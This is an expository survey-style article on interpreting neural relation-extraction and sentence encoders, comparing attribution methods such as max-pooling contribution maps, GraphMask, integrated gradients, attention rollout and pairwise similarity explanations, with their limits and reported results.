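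Before printing the list, the researchers removed three kinds of links "for clarity": links to common punctuation, links to common prepositions ("of", "to" and "by"), and links between words of the same entity. Some of these links probably scored high, since there would otherwise have been little need to remove them. Because of this filter, readers can't tell from the table whether prepositions had small shares.

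Some function words remain in the listed links. The first link listed for a person's employer joins "a" to "member", the first for an organisation's founding date joins "was" to "founded", and the first for subsidiaries joins "'s" to the subject. The link with "a" need not contradict the claim that the network ignores determiners, because a link's score is the sum of the scores of its two words. If "member" won 40 dimensions and "a" won none, the link would still score 40. Frequency may also play a part. "Member" can be linked to a person's name in several ways, which would count as different links, while "a" attaches to "member" in nearly the same way every time. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they totalled or averaged the scores over sentences, and a total would favour common links.

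The caption describes these as the links that contribute most to the classification, but the score measures only contributions to the sentence vector.

Such a list can still be useful. The top link for shareholders contains the name "Buffett", which Zhang and colleagues attribute in a footnote to bias in the dataset, where the name appears too often in contexts about shareholding. Their masking hides only the two entities in question, so other names stay visible. The ranking revealed an unintended association in the network that the accuracy score alone would not have shown.

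### What the network loses without the tree

Zhang and colleagues also ran an ablation study, removing parts of the C-GCN and measuring the F1 score on the development set. Each score is the median of five trained models.

| Version of the network | F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete C-GCN | 67.4 |
| Without entity vectors and feed-forward layers | 66.4 |
| Without the LSTM | 65.5 |
| Without the links of the tree | 64.2 |
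| Without feed-forward layers, LSTM and links | 57.1 |
| Without all of these and without pruning | 47.4 |

Removing the links lowers the score by 3.2 points, more than removing any other single part. Each word then keeps only its self-loop, so the graph layers pass no information between words. Pruning still uses the tree to choose which words reach the pooling step, based on their distance from the path. The 3.2-point drop therefore reflects only the value of passing information along the links.

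The last two rows show that once the network has no LSTM, links or feed-forward layers, removing the pruning as well lowers F1 by another 9.7 points. A complete C-GCN would probably lose much less, since the LSTM can make up for some of the missing structure. The table supports this, because the drops from removing each of the three parts alone add up to 6.1 points, while removing all three together lowers F1 by 10.3.

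These results show that the tree matters to this network's accuracy, which the shaded sentences could not have shown. They cover thousands of examples, including those the network gets wrong, and measure the final answer instead of an intermediate vector. But each row describes a network trained under different conditions, so the results show what a network can achieve without the tree. They don't show how the complete network uses the tree in a given sentence, or whether it relies on the path in particular.

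### Is the neighbourhood of the path the right choice?

The peak at K = 1 suggested that a relation extraction model needs the path and the words beside it, and that the rest is mostly noise. In *Attention Guided Graph Convolutional Networks for Relation Extraction*, Guo, Zhang and Lu (2019) had the network learn which parts of the sentence to use. Their first block of layers uses the dependency tree as it is. Later blocks replace it with a graph that links every word to every other, and an attention mechanism calculates the strength of each link. They call this soft pruning, because the network can weaken a link without deleting it. They also added shortcuts that give each layer the output of all earlier ones.

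With the full tree, this network reached an F1 of 69.0 on TACRED. With trees pruned in advance, it scored 67.0 at K = 0, 67.9 at K = 1 and 67.5 at K = 2. The full tree's advantage is less certain than it looks, because the 69.0 comes from one training run, and five runs averaged 68.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. But using the full tree no longer lowered the score. The drop that Zhang and colleagues saw with full trees apparently happened because their network had no good way to filter out the extra words.

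Guo and colleagues also ran the 2018 GCN on biomedical texts, where the task was to find relations between drugs, genes and mutations, sometimes across several sentences. The best setting of K depended on the version of the task. For drug–mutation pairs with five possible labels, the GCN was most accurate with the full tree (74.3%), followed by K = 1 (73.6%) and the path alone (72.3%). For drug–gene–mutation triples with a yes-or-no label, the path alone did best. In one example, the phrase "partial response" decides the relation but lies too far from the path to be included with K = 0 or K = 1, and the GCN got the example wrong with both settings.

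The tree can guide the flow of information between words, as in the graph layers, or determine which words max pooling may draw on. Nguyen, Dernoncourt and Nguyen (2019) compared these two uses in *On the Effectiveness of the Pooling Methods for Biomedical Relation Extraction*. They combined four encoders with five ways of selecting words for pooling and tested all 20 combinations on two datasets, one about drug interactions and one about bacteria.

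Adding graph layers to a bidirectional LSTM lowered the F1 score in all ten comparisons, by between 0.3 and 1.4 points. Using the tree to choose which words to pool mostly helped. With the plain LSTM on the bacteria data, pooling over the whole sentence gave 59.9, pooling over the path gave 61.9, and adding the words attached to the path gave 62.4. On the drug data, the path alone scored lower than the whole sentence (71.1 against 73.1), but the path with its attached words again scored best, at 73.9. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of relations per sentence. Sentences about bacteria often state several relations, and the path filters out words that belong to the others.

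This fits the large effect of pruning in the 2018 ablations. It also affects how to read a map with a dark path, because much of the benefit of syntax in these systems comes from a hand-written rule that determines in advance which words can receive any colour.

### Which links does a trained network need?

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduced a method called GraphMask. Unlike the experiments so far, it looks inside a trained network to find which links the network can do without. For every link in every graph layer, a small additional network either lets the information through or replaces it with a fixed vector. The researchers train this small network to block as many links as possible while keeping the original network's output almost the same, so the links it blocks were unnecessary for the prediction.

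The alternative of searching each sentence for the smallest set of links that gives the same answer is misleading, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues showed with an artificial task. A network had to decide whether one colour of link was more common than another, which requires counting every link of both colours. A single link of the more common colour was enough to produce the right answer, so the search recovered only 16.7% of the links that mattered. GraphMask recovered all of them with a precision of 98.8%, because it learns one rule for the whole dataset and has no access to the network's answer when selecting links.

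They then applied GraphMask to semantic role labelling, the task of finding who did what to whom for a given verb or noun. Like relation extraction, this task depends on the grammatical connection between two words. The system was an LSTM with one graph layer over the dependency tree. GraphMask could block 96% of the messages passed along the links while lowering F1 by 0.62 points. It kept almost every link that directly joined the verb or noun to one of its roles. The pattern was less regular on longer paths. For verbs, the system used at least the last link in 90% of two-link paths, but in only 21% of paths with three or more links. A version with two graph layers and no LSTM needed 16% of the messages.

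This result supports the general idea that a graph network can depend on a few grammatical links and ignore the rest. It also suggests that the dependence is strongest when a single link joins the two words, and that putting an LSTM beneath the graph network reduces the need for the tree. Similar evidence would be useful for relation extraction, but these experiments covered role labelling and question answering, so they do not show whether the same holds for the C-GCN.

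The study found that numbers already in the network can be a misleading guide to a link's importance. The role labeller multiplies each message by a trained gate between 0 and 1. When the researchers dropped the 42% of messages with the lowest gates, the F1 score fell by 16.1 points, even though those gates had already scaled the messages down.

### Accurate models without a parse tree

Relation extraction soon moved to BERT and similar language models, which receive no parse tree. *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?* (Sachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether adding a parse tree still helps. One version of the model had graph layers on top of BERT, and another fed syntactic information into BERT's own attention layers.

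BERT scored 77.1 on TACRED by itself, 77.4 with graph layers on top, and 72.5 with syntax in the attention layers. A graph convolutional network without BERT scored 71.7. These figures are not comparable with those from 2018, because Sachan and colleagues used a version of TACRED with corrected labels. Crowd workers had made frequent errors in the original labels, and correcting them matters for small differences between models, such as the C-GCN's 1.3-point lead over the LSTM in 2018, which was measured on the uncorrected data.

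A gain of 0.3 points is very small, possibly because the trees came from an automatic parser and contained mistakes. In semantic role labelling, where trees made by human annotators exist, adding them raised BERT's score on one benchmark from 87.5 to 91.0, but adding automatic parses brought little or no gain. Sachan and colleagues conclude that BERT has already learned most of what an automatic parse could add. They rightly call their evidence indirect, since a model could also score well because the task requires little syntax.

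*Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) makes this second explanation more plausible. The researchers trained relation extraction encoders on TACRED, froze them, and then trained a new classifier to predict a property of the sentence from the pooled representation alone, a method called probing. One of the 14 properties was the depth of the dependency path between the entities, divided into six classes.

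Always guessing the most common class gives 28.4% accuracy, and predicting from only the number of words between the entities gives 35.3%. The probe reached 44.0% with vectors from a convolutional network and 41.7% with vectors from a bidirectional LSTM. Both encoders had therefore learned a little about the syntactic path without access to a parse tree.

Comparing versions of the same encoder is more informative. When Alt and colleagues masked the entities and gave the convolutional network word vectors from BERT, its F1 score for relations rose from 55.9 to as much as 66.1. But the probe's accuracy for path depth fell to 35.1%, about the same as that of a probe given only word distance. The better relation extractor held less recoverable information about the path. Depth is only one feature of a path, and a probe can miss information that a classifier would detect. Still, this result is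 hard to reconcile with the idea that accurate relation extraction requires a detailed record of the path.

### Correct answers from the wrong cues

Much of a model's apparent skill can come from recognising the entities rather than following the grammar. Zhang and colleagues found an example on SemEval, a smaller dataset whose entities researchers usually leave unmasked. They reduced every sentence to its subject and object entities joined by "and", and an LSTM trained on the results still reached an F1 of 65.1. A model trained on complete sentences with visible entities scored 83.6, but fell to 62.4 when they replaced the entities in the development set with a marker for unknown words.

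Masking removes this shortcut but leaves others, because the masks still show the type of each entity. In *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) suspected that models trained on TACRED check only whether the sentence mentions the relation and whether the two entities have suitable types. Given "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", such a model would correctly give 1561 as Ed's year of birth, but it would also give 1561 as John's, since the sentence mentions a birth and John is a person.

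This rarely lowers a classifier's score on TACRED, because only 17.2% of the dataset's sentences have more than one labelled pair. The researchers therefore built a test set of 3,000 Wikipedia sentences with 10,844 labelled pairs, in which several pairs have the right types. They tested four classifiers based on BERT-style models, which all score between 67 and 72 on TACRED. The one based on SpanBERT was right for 89.7% of the pairs that had the relation, but for only 42.5% of those that did not. The other three were right for about 63% to 65% of the pairs without the relation. SpanBERT's result is partly due to the test's design, since the researchers had used that model to find suspicious sentences. The other models did not have that disadvantage but show the same tendency.

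The failure seems to come from the training data rather than the models themselves. The original data rarely required SpanBERT to identify which entities the event involved. When Rosenman and colleagues added half of the new examples to the training data, its accuracy on pairs without the relation in the other half rose from 41.6% to 83.4%.

A contribution map would probably not have revealed this problem. In the sentence about Ed and John, "born" indicates the relation and would be dark for either pair. In a normal parse it is also on the dependency path for both, since the route from John to 1561 goes through "son", "Ed" and "born". A reader would see a dark, sensible word on the path in both the correct and the incorrect case. A model that focuses on the path may therefore still be using the shortcut, which ignores how the path connects the entities. Rosenman and colleagues did not test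 graph networks, so the C-GCN may be less prone to the shortcut, but its maps cannot show whether it is.

In *Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents*, Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues (2023) compared how much of a sentence people and models need to name the relation between two entities. They first revealed only the entities, then the words that depend on them grammatically, then the verbs on the syntactic path between them, then all the words between the entities, and finally the rest of the sentence. People could stop as soon as they were sure. For the model, a version of RoBERTa, the researchers stopped when its answer matched the one it gave for the complete sentence and the probability of that answer exceeded a threshold.

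The data came from ACE 05, a collection of mostly news texts, and every entity pair had some relation. Two annotators who worked through 220 examples usually needed some context to identify the relation, and where a verb expressed it, they often needed words from the wider sentence. The model often gave its final answer from the entities alone. Its F1 was 0.86 on those examples and 0.77 on the others, so this shortcut worked well in this dataset.

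To test whether a change of context would change the model's answer, Klöser and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite sentences so that the same two entities stood in a different relation, as in the contrast between "the wife of one of my friends" and "his wife and one of my friends are coworkers". The model changed its answer in only 41% of 120 rewrites of examples it had solved from the entities alone, compared with 84% of 120 rewrites of other examples. Each group was based on just 12 entity pairs, and the results varied widely between pairs. The setting also favours shortcuts more than Zhang and colleagues' does, because the model was given the actual words of the entities and could not answer "no relation".

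An attribution method did not reveal the problem. Klöser and colleagues also used gradients to delete the least influential words one at a time, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This rarely left only the entities, as it should have if the model needed nothing else. The remaining words made the model seem to use context, although on this dataset it often reached the same answer without any.

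## Does a coloured position stand for the word written there?

A contribution map scores positions but labels each one with the word written there, so readers naturally take dark shading on "born" as a fact about that word. They are right if the vector at each position depends only on the word written there. Few language encoders since 2017 meet that condition, but a well-known network for three-dimensional shapes does, apart from one component. That network illustrates how much can be proved from a max-pooling map when positions do not exchange information.

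### Points that are processed alone

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that recognises objects such as chairs and tables from a point cloud, an unordered set of points on an object's surface. In the basic version, each point consists of three coordinates. The same small network turns each point into a vector of 1,024 numbers without access to any other point. Max pooling then combines these vectors, and a classifier names the object.

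Qi and colleagues proved that, with this design, every point cloud has a critical set containing at most as many points as the pooled vector has dimensions, and that removing any points outside this set leaves the pooled vector unchanged.

The proof starts by choosing, for each dimension, a point that has the largest value there. Removing any other point does not change the vectors of the remaining points, because the network computes each vector separately. The chosen points still supply every maximum, so the pooled vector and the classifier's output stay the same. Adding points has no effect on either, provided that none of their values exceeds the existing maximum in any dimension.

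For such a network, a point with a 0% share under the counting rule can always be removed without changing the output. The theorem does not determine how many points have a zero share. The pooled vector has 1,024 dimensions and the standard input has 1,024 points, so every point could in principle be critical, though many are not. Qi and colleagues plotted the critical points of several objects and found that they roughly trace the object's skeleton. When they removed a random half of the points, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points.

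The complete PointNet also has two alignment networks, which weaken the guarantee. The first processes the whole cloud and outputs a 3 × 3 matrix. The main network multiplies the coordinates of every point by this matrix so that differently oriented objects end up in a similar orientation. The second does the same for the point vectors at an intermediate stage, using a 64 × 64 matrix. Both alignment networks use max pooling over all points. A point that supplies no maximum in the final pooling step may still supply one in an alignment network, and removing it would then change the matrix and with it the vector of every other point.

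Keeping the critical points of all three pooling steps repairs the theorem but raises the limit from 1,024 points to 3,072. The alignment networks increased accuracy on a benchmark of 40 object types from 87.1% to 89.2%, but the deletion experiment used the version without them. So even in this favourable case, the version whose maps are easiest to interpret is less accurate.

### What a graph network puts at the position of "a"

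The layers before pooling in a language encoder mainly serve to exchange information between positions. This context mixing lets a network distinguish a river bank from a savings bank, but it also means that the vector at a position no longer represents only the word written there.

The effect is easy to calculate in the graph network of Zhang and colleagues, because each layer averages a word's vector with those of its grammatical neighbours. In "He was not a relative of Mike Cane", the determiner "a" is linked only to "relative". After the first layer, the vector at "a" is half "a" and half "relative". The second layer averages this vector with the new one for "relative", which by then includes all five of that word's neighbours.

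Counting only the averaging, and leaving aside the trained matrices and the ReLU, the position of "a" ends up with these weights:

- one third from "a"
- one third from "relative"
- one twelfth each from "he", "was", "not" and "Mike Cane"

The noun therefore has as much weight at this position as the determiner. If "a" were dark on the map, the noun might be the reason, and if it were pale, some of the determiner's influence might appear at other positions.

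If the network used mean pooling on this fragment, each of the seven positions would have a weight of 14%. But adding up each word's contributions across all positions would give "relative" 30% and "a" 11%. The noun has more because its five links carry its vector to every other position within two layers.

Mixing also removes the guarantee that deleting a word with a share of zero leaves the pooled vector unchanged. Suppose that in one dimension, three units of the sentence, "not", "relative" and "Mike Cane", have invented starting values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, and that "relative" is linked to the other two. Averaging each unit once with those linked to it gives "not" 0.5, "relative" 0.6 and "Mike Cane" 0.5. Max pooling therefore selects "relative", even though it started with the lowest value, and "not" has a share of zero. But if "not" is deleted, the value at "relative" becomes the average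 of 0.2 and 0.8, and the pooled value falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

In the C-GCN, the mixing starts earlier, because the bidirectional LSTM runs before pruning. The 18 words cut from the sentence about Mandelbrot may therefore have affected the vectors of the words that remain. A Transformer has no grammatical links to limit the mixing.

### How much of a word stays in its place

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in a 12-layer BERT. They used 408 sentence pairs, averaging 58 tokens per pair, and asked two questions about the vector at each position.

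The researchers first tested whether the vector still reveals which token it started from. They trained a linear transformation to map each vector back to its original input vector, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text. Even after the last layer, this identified the correct token in 93% of cases.

The second question was how much each input token contributes to the vector. The researchers used gradients to calculate how strongly the vector responds to a tiny change in each input token, then converted the sizes of these responses into percentages. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own token at about 30% of positions.

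The two results are compatible. The average share among 58 tokens is 1.7%, so a token with 10.7% has about six times the average. That is enough to recognise it, but almost nine tenths of the measured sensitivity is still to the rest of the text. Much of this comes from nearby words, and the contribution of distant words grows in the later layers. A coloured position in BERT's last layer is therefore better understood as standing for a word in its context than for the word alone.

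Brunner and colleagues found that, from the fourth layer on, most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept a larger contribution at their own positions than determiners, prepositions and conjunctions did. The shade on a determiner is therefore an especially weak guide to what the determiner contributed.

The marker at the start of BERT's input, whose vector often serves as the pooled representation, drew most heavily on tokens around the boundary between the two sentences. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training, which used the marker's vector to predict whether the second sentence followed the first. A model trained further for sentence embeddings may draw on the tokens in different proportions.

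Their percentages measure sensitivity to very small changes, so they are not fractions of the information in a vector. If a word's influence has already reached its limit, a small change in its vector may have no effect, even if removing the word would have one. Integrated gradients, a widely used input attribution method, addresses this weakness.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only this gradient would give the input no credit for the output of 1, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

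Their solution is to follow the gradient along a path. The researcher chooses a baseline, which is an input meant to represent the absence of information, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. For each number in the input, the method averages the gradient over the whole path and multiplies it by the distance that this number has moved:

attribution(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x(i) dα, with α from 0 to 1

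Here x is the input, b is the baseline, F is the network's output, and α is the fraction of the path covered. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property known as completeness. A computer has to approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Comparing the total with the actual difference is a convenient way to check whether enough points were used.

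For text, each word's attribution is the sum over the numbers in its input vector. A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but the choice is less obvious for text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for each word, because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. They acknowledge that this baseline corresponds to no actual text. The intermediate points on the path don't either, so the method relies on how the network behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data.

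They also applied the method to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question requires. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for a numeric answer, but the name "Charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. A map of input words can reveal this sort of unintended association directly, with no doubt about which position the information came from.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients by listing properties that a good attribution method should have. For example, two networks that always give the same output should get the same attributions, and two inputs with identical roles and values should get equal credit. They proved that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that treats such symmetrical inputs equally. They did not validate the method by testing whether it finds the right words, arguing that such tests cannot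 separate a faulty attribution from a faulty model or from the effect of an unnatural input.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and proves new versions of those claims from different sets of properties. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that curved paths also satisfy all of the original properties except possibly symmetry. Whoever makes the heat map therefore still has to choose a path and a baseline, and either choice can change which words appear dark.

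Such a choice can matter a lot with max pooling. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their method, integrated gradients, with Shapley values, which add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average the resulting changes. When a function returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley method gives each input half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

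A maximum has the same ambiguity. In the earlier example with "the", "founder" and "Galleon", the late-layer values in the first dimension were 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. With a baseline of zero for these values, integrated gradients gives all the credit to "founder", because it has the largest value at every point on the path. Shapley values give "founder" 65%, "Galleon" 27% and "the" 8%. "Galleon" gets credit because it would have supplied the maximum if "founder" had been absent.

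### From one output to a whole vector

Integrated gradients explains a single number, but a pooled representation has hundreds, so Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, applied the method to each dimension. This gives an attribution for each pair of a number in a word's input vector and a number in the sentence embedding. They squared all of a word's attributions, added them up and took the square root. To compare sentences of different lengths, they divided each word's result by the average for its sentence.

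Kurita and colleagues used a baseline that kept BERT's markers at the two ends and replaced every word between them with the padding token, which models use to fill unused space. They tested only this baseline and note that there is no consensus on the right one for sentence encoders. They used the resulting weights to study which words contrastive training emphasises, and repeated the analysis with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

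Squaring the attributions removes their signs, and the results no longer add up to the embedding. Suppose one word adds (0.6, −0.6) to a two-dimensional embedding and another adds (0, 0.6), for a total of (0.6, 0). With a single input number per word, the rule of Kurita and colleagues would give the words 59% and 41%, even though the second word only cancels part of the first word's contribution. Projecting both contributions onto the final direction, as in the formula for mean pooling, gives 100% and 0%. The first pair of percentages describes how much each word moves the embedding in any direction, while the second counts only movement towards its final position. A caption should specify which of these the map shows.

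The choice also affects the amount of computation. For one sentence, a 768-dimensional embedding and a 50-point path require 38,400 gradient calculations if the researcher treats each dimension separately. The projection requires only 50, because the final direction is fixed and the network's movement along it is a single number.

Tehenan and colleagues object that using methods of this kind to explain the similarity of sentence embeddings is extremely demanding to compute. They add that going all the way back to the input is impractical, so researchers have to stop at an arbitrary middle layer. The positions in that layer have already exchanged some information, so a map made from it still has a weaker version of the original problem.

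### Attention rollout

Tracing information back to the words in a Transformer takes less computation with attention weights. A single layer's weights describe only one exchange of information between positions, so *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) combines the weights across layers with a method called attention rollout.

Rollout first averages each layer's attention weights over all heads. A Transformer also adds each position's old vector to the result of attention, through a bypass called a residual connection, so some of the information stays in place. Rollout represents this by averaging the attention weights with a table in which every position gives all its weight to itself, which keeps half of each position's weight where it is. It then multiplies the tables of successive layers to trace the weights back to the input.

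Take just two words, "a" and "relative", with the same invented weights in two layers. "A" gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to "relative", and "relative" gives 60% to "a" and 40% to itself. After accounting for the residual connection, the position of "a" has 60% from itself and 40% from "relative", while the position of "relative" has 30% from "a" and 70% from itself. Multiplying this table by itself gives the result after two layers:

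| Position | From "a" | From "relative" |
|---|---|---|
| a | 48% | 52% |
| relative | 39% | 61% |

The position of "a" now draws more on "relative" than on "a". If the model pools by taking one position's vector, the map should use that position's row. For mean pooling, averaging the rows gives "a" 43.5% and "relative" 56.5%.

Rollout needs only one run of the model and some matrix multiplications, but it makes strong assumptions. It treats an attention weight as the fraction of information that moves, although vectors with the same weight can differ greatly in length. It assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection in every layer. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which transform each position's vector between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the method to study Transformers and explicitly interprets its results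 as propagation through attention, not as an exact account of how the model's internal vectors develop.

Many different sets of attention weights can also give exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so for texts longer than 64 tokens, some of the weight that rollout passes on may have no effect on the output.

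Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small Transformer with six layers, trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. For the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. It was 0.70 for attention flow, a more complicated variant that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass through them.

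The improvement was much smaller on a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients on 100 examples, using a DistilBERT model (a compact version of BERT) trained to classify sentiment. The correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. Gradients are an imperfect standard, but correlations this low give little reason to trust a rollout map of such a model.

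Generative language models add another difficulty, because each position can draw only on earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout would then favour the first tokens, and they recommend a correction. *AtMan* (2023) compared an adapted version of rollout with its own method on generative models. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan. The comparison deserves some caution because it comes from the developers of a competing method, but the gap is wide. *AtMan* also found attention flow too computationally demanding to evaluate on large language models.

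### Carrying each word's part through the network

A researcher can split the vectors themselves instead of tracing percentages. After an attention step, the vector at a position is the sum of its old vector and the transformed vectors that arrived from all positions. This sum can be separated exactly into one part for each source. If the researcher holds the scaling factor fixed, the normalisation that follows rescales each part in the same way as the sum.

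ALTI and GlobEnc, both from 2022, use such a split within each layer. They convert the parts into percentages, which ALTI bases on how close each part is to the whole and GlobEnc on each part's length. Both then combine the layers by multiplication, as rollout does. Measuring the parts corrects rollout's assumptions that vectors are equally long and that half of every vector stays in place. But the percentages don't record direction, so neither method can detect when two parts cancel out in a later layer.

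DecompX, from 2023, avoids this by keeping the parts as vectors until the last layer. The feed-forward network makes this difficult because it applies a curved function to the whole sum, and the result can't be divided exactly among the parts. DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line that gives the same result at the observed value. The parts still add up to the model's actual vector, but a different way of dividing the feed-forward step could give different parts.

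This method suits a pooled representation because averaging a word's parts over all positions gives that word's contribution to a mean-pooled vector. The projection then turns the contribution into a share. In the resulting contribution map, the colour on "relative" would include what the word contributed at every position. The main drawback is memory use, because the method needs a separate vector for each pair of positions. For 512 tokens and 768 dimensions, that is about 200 million numbers per layer.

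GlobEnc validated its scores mainly by comparing them with gradient-based ones. DecompX removed the highest-scoring words and measured how the prediction changed. The second test is more direct, since agreement between two attribution methods could also mean that they share an error.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which measures mixing by intervening in the model. Within one layer, the method sets the vector that a position passes to the others to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how far the output at each of the other positions moves. The calculation includes every component of the layer, so it needs no special rule for the feed-forward network.

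The paper reports that Value Zeroing did better than other measures in comparisons with words that linguistic rules identify as relevant, in probing, and in tests of faithfulness. The method requires a separate calculation for every position in every layer. It also covers only one layer at a time, so tracing a pooled vector back to the input words still requires combining the layers, for example by rollout. A vector of zeros is artificial too, and the model's response to it may be poor evidence of how the model handles normal text.

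### Which word matched which?

The methods so far assign a pooled vector to the words of one text. For the similarity between two texts, a map should show which word in one matched which word in the other. Mean pooling seems to make this easy. If p is the average of n token vectors x, and q the average of m token vectors y, their dot product splits exactly into pairs of positions:

p · q = Σ x(i) · y(j) / (n × m)

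The similarity is a sum over all pairs, so each pair makes a definite contribution to it. Some search systems use a related comparison. ColBERT, for example, keeps the token vectors of both texts, finds the best match in the document for each query token, and adds up the scores.

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, warn that such an alignment can be deceptive. The last layer's vectors contain so much context that they no longer represent only the words at their positions. For example, two function words might match strongly because both vectors include information about the same noun.

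Möller, Nikolaev and Padó addressed this in 2023 by extending integrated gradients to pairs of inputs. For a text a and a baseline r, completeness means that the change in the embedding F equals a table of averaged gradients J multiplied by the change in the input:

F(a) − F(r) = J(a) × (a − r)

The same holds for a second text, b. The dot product of the two changes is a sum in which every term combines one input number from a with one from b. Adding up the terms for each pair of words produces a grid, with the words of one text along the side and those of the other along the top. Each cell shows how much its pair contributed to the dot product. Opitz and colleagues call the method integrated Jacobians, because a Jacobian is a table of gradients.

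The grid adds up to the dot product of the two changes, which equals the similarity of the embeddings only if the terms involving the baseline disappear. They disappear if the baseline's embedding is zero, but an ordinary model does not guarantee this, so the exact version of the method requires fine-tuning the model. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, with a similarity of 0.618 and 50 points on the path, the total was off by 0.001. In 2024 the same group introduced an approximate version for unmodified models. Opitz and colleagues, who include Möller, report that its attributions correlate sufficiently with the exact ones.

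Vasileiou and Eberle applied a different method, BiLRP, to text encoders in 2024. Eberle and others had developed it for images. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output's value backwards through the network, one layer at a time, using a fixed rule for each type of layer. BiLRP does this separately for every dimension of both embeddings, then multiplies the two resulting tables to obtain a grid of word pairs.

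BiLRP's rules approximate each layer with a linear function, so it needs no path. However, the results depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. This is a serious defect for explaining a model's behaviour, but less serious for a researcher who wants to know how a particular network reaches its result.

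Both methods need a lot of computation. According to Opitz and colleagues, they require a backward pass through the network for every dimension of each embedding, or 1,536 passes for a pair of 768-dimensional embeddings. Integrated Jacobians repeats these passes at each point on the path. The tables also take up a lot of memory. For a text of 100 tokens whose input vectors have 768 numbers each, one table has about 59 million entries.

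Opitz and colleagues suggest BiLRP for explaining a standard search index without changing the model, and the exact version of integrated Jacobians when users also need to know how trustworthy the explanation is. The measurable error of integrated Jacobians only partly supports the second recommendation. It shows whether the cells add up to the similarity, but many different grids have the same total, including one that assigns the entire similarity to a pair of commas. Opitz and colleagues also caution against treating any of these methods as the one true explanation, and advise using several as independent evidence.

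## Do sentence encoders ignore function words?

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues concluded that their network learns to ignore determiners, and researchers have since made similar claims about function words in general. "Ignore" can mean at least three things here:

- The word's position supplies little of the pooled vector. This is what a contribution map measures.
- The word has little effect, so deleting it hardly changes the pooled vector or the answer.
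- The task rarely requires the word, so a model could score well without it.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. In the sentence about Mike Cane, "not" could contribute little to the pooled vector and still determine the answer, while "a" could have a large share that comes mostly from "relative" and have little effect of its own. A word that the task does not require may also strongly affect a model's output, which is a fault in the model. Function words differ from each other, so evidence about "the" is not enough to draw conclusions about "with" or "not".

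### Maps before and after training

Conneau and colleagues drew max-pooling maps for an untrained and a trained version of InferSent. Both versions started from the same stored word vectors, so any difference between the maps comes from what the recurrent network learned. The training task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Before training, the maxima were spread fairly evenly except at the two ends of the sentence, and after training they were concentrated on the words that carry most of the meaning.

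This is evidence that training reduces the share of less meaningful words. The 2018 maps could not provide such evidence because they had no untrained baseline. However, the evidence covers only two pairs of sentences, and in both pairs one sentence follows from the other. The maps therefore include no contradiction, where a word like "not" is most likely to decide the answer. Conneau and colleagues also note that the trained encoder still takes something from every position, which they attribute to context mixing.

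Their results indicate when an even spread of contributions across tokens hurts performance. With a simple classifier trained on top, the untrained encoder reached 77.5% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, against 79.9% for the trained one. For sorting questions by type, the scores were 85.8% and 88.7%. The gap was much wider when they compared sentences directly by cosine similarity, where the correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.39 for the untrained encoder and 0.68 for the trained one. One likely reason is that a classifier can learn which dimensions to disregard, while cosine similarity uses them all. If so, a large share for function words is a bigger problem in search than in classification, though training also changes other things about an encoder besides these shares.

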